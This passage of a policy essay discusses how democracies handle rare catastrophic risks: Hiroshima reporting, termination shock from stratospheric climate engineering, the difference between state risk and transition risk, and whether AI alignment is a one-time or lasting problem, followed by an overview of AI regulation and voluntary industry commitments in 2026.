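### Dangers that people can picture

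In August 1946 the *New Yorker* devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's report on six survivors of Hiroshima. Runciman told Cohen that the report made the public conscious of a great danger, as did two later pieces in the magazine, Rachel Carson's on pesticides and Hannah Arendt's on the trial of Adolf Eichmann. He thinks climate change is a harder subject because it is slow and global. He also thinks intelligent machines are much harder for a democratic public to think about than an economic depression.

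*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) suggests that people misjudge and neglect rare catastrophes because they have little experience to learn from. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people suffer losses that can teach them to act together. Hiroshima gave people some experience of nuclear war without ending civilisation. COVID-19 gave them some experience of a pandemic, though a far milder one than an engineered pathogen might cause. Nobody has yet seen what happens when large-scale climate engineering suddenly stops.

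AI is an unusual case because films showed machines turning on people long before anyone could build such machines. A vivid picture may help voters take a danger seriously, but it can also draw their attention to the wrong danger. Even a vivid and accurate picture is not enough, since many Americans who feared nuclear war still cared more about unemployment when they voted.

### Cooling that must not stop

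In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, the closest parallel to nuclear deterrence is climate engineering. Rendall thinks cooling the planet with sulphates would reduce the harm from warming each year but create a danger of sudden heating if the programme ended, much as deterrence makes wars rarer but worse.

The danger arises because half of the particles are gone after about eight months, while much of the carbon dioxide whose warming effect they hide stays in the air for centuries, so aircraft would have to keep replacing the particles. If the flights stopped for good, at least half of the hidden warming would return within a decade, according to the Royal Society. Researchers call this "termination shock".

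Suppose that emissions continue and a cooling programme offsets an extra 0.2°C of warming every decade. If it failed after ten years, at least 0.1°C would come back over the next decade, on top of any new warming. If it failed after a century, it would have been offsetting 2°C, and at least 1°C would come back in a decade, several times the recent rate of warming. If the chance of permanent failure were 0.5 per cent a year, the programme would have about a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years and a 39 per cent chance of failing within a century. The people who started it would get cooler summers at little risk, but their great-grandchildren would face a much larger shock if it failed.

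In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, who wants citizen juries to consider existential decisions, examined what might cause such a failure. Smoke from a nuclear war could cool the world at first, but the hidden warming could then return if the war had destroyed the aircraft and airfields. They cite one model that put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year. A severe solar storm could also disable the programme's electronics. Estimates of the chance of such a storm over roughly a decade range from under 0.5 per cent to about 20 per cent.

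Other researchers think termination shock is easier to avoid. Governments would have several months to resume spraying before temperatures jumped, and both the Royal Society and SRM360's *What is termination shock?* accept that restarting within that time would prevent the worst effects. Spraying is also cheap enough that rich countries could probably pay for it even after losing three-quarters of their income.

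Tang and Kemp answer that governments often fail to act even when the benefits far exceed the costs. By one estimate, three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought benefits of 17.4 trillion dollars at a cost of at most 120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. The comparison is not quite fair, because vaccine shortages mostly hurt people in poorer countries, while the warming that returned after a programme stopped would also affect the countries with the aircraft. Tang and Kemp themselves think that only a global calamity could stop a large programme for years, and that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk.

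Rendall's example depends on governments continuing to emit greenhouse gases while the shield is in place. They could instead use the cooling temporarily while they cut emissions and removed carbon dioxide from the air, then gradually phase it out. But the Royal Society warns that nobody could know at the start how long the programme would have to last, and that it might be centuries. Even a large termination shock might also not be an existential catastrophe.

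Citizens have had more chance to object to climate engineering than they had to the atomic bomb, which was first tested without any local vote. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted to block an experiment that sprayed sea salt into the air, and by October 2025 four American states had banned this kind of work. But no binding international rules exist specifically for climate engineering, and in 2019 and 2024 governments at the United Nations Environment Assembly failed to agree to commission an assessment of it.

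Once a large spraying programme was running, voters would have less freedom to end it than to give up nuclear weapons. A party that promised to scrap the weapons could do so in office, whatever the military consequences. Stopping the spraying at once would cause the shock that people feared, so a party could safely offer only a gradual phase-out, which would need the support of many later governments.

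### State risks and transition risks

Climate engineering could be a permanent condition or a transition to a safer one, and the difference affects how people should respond. A state risk accumulates over time, while a transition risk, also called a "step risk", comes from making a change and ends once the change is complete. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

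With a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent after 21 years and 63 per cent after two centuries. A transition with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe carries that risk once, whether it takes five years or fifty. People therefore have a reason to get out of a state risk quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a transition. Going slowly is worthwhile if it makes the transition safer.

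Many people regard AI much more capable than humans as a transition risk. On this view, the danger ends once people have "aligned" such a system, meaning that it reliably does what they intend. An aligned system might then help to end state risks such as nuclear war, so each year of delay could mean another year of exposure to those risks.

Rendall doubts that the danger would end so easily. He cites the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, who argue in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) that people wrongly assume alignment is a mainly technical problem with a yes-or-no solution. They worry that this assumption encourages companies to move irresponsibly fast. Rendall compares alignment to curing all disease rather than curing polio, and adds that even a solved problem might not stay solved. If it did not, AI would also be a state risk, and rushing through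 the transition would not bring lasting safety.

He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that cared only about its expected earnings would take another step as long as the chance of disaster was below 80 per cent, because at 80 per cent a one-in-five chance of five times the money is worth the same as staying put. Even with only a 10 per cent chance of disaster at each step, the climbers would be more likely than not to die within seven steps.

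The climbing analogy leaves out what AI companies might learn as they build more powerful systems. They can test their systems at each stage, but they may still repeat mistakes, just as NORAD repeated one of its own despite having had warning. A single aligned AI system powerful enough to stop every dangerous rival might end the risk, but whoever controlled it would have the kind of power that makes people fear a world state.

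### Who controls AI in 2026

Some elected bodies have begun to regulate AI companies. The European Parliament and national governments adopted rules on general-purpose AI models in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, fine companies and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the European market. California has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws force companies to disclose information, whereas the American atomic energy law of 1946 kept information secret. None of them lets voters decide how capable AI should become, and the European Union cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere.

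The American federal government has relied more on the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. Although voters can punish a president for relying on it, they cannot remove the executives who have to carry it out.

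Some people in the industry want to go further. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal, called for a coordinated slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two need rivals to agree, because one company gains little by slowing down while the others continue. If the companies set the pace themselves, they would be acting as Dahl's guardians, with a financial interest in the result. Landemore's proposed world assembly would give that choice to citizens.

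Private ownership of AI may still leave more room for democracy than government control of the bomb did. Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was building only when he became president, and the public found out when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Millions of people have used AI systems, employees of AI companies can speak to journalists, and legislators can question executives in public. But companies also keep trade secrets and lobby against laws they dislike. This openness could also end if governments came to see advanced AI mainly as a weapon and moved it into secret programmes, as they did with atomic physics in the 1940s.
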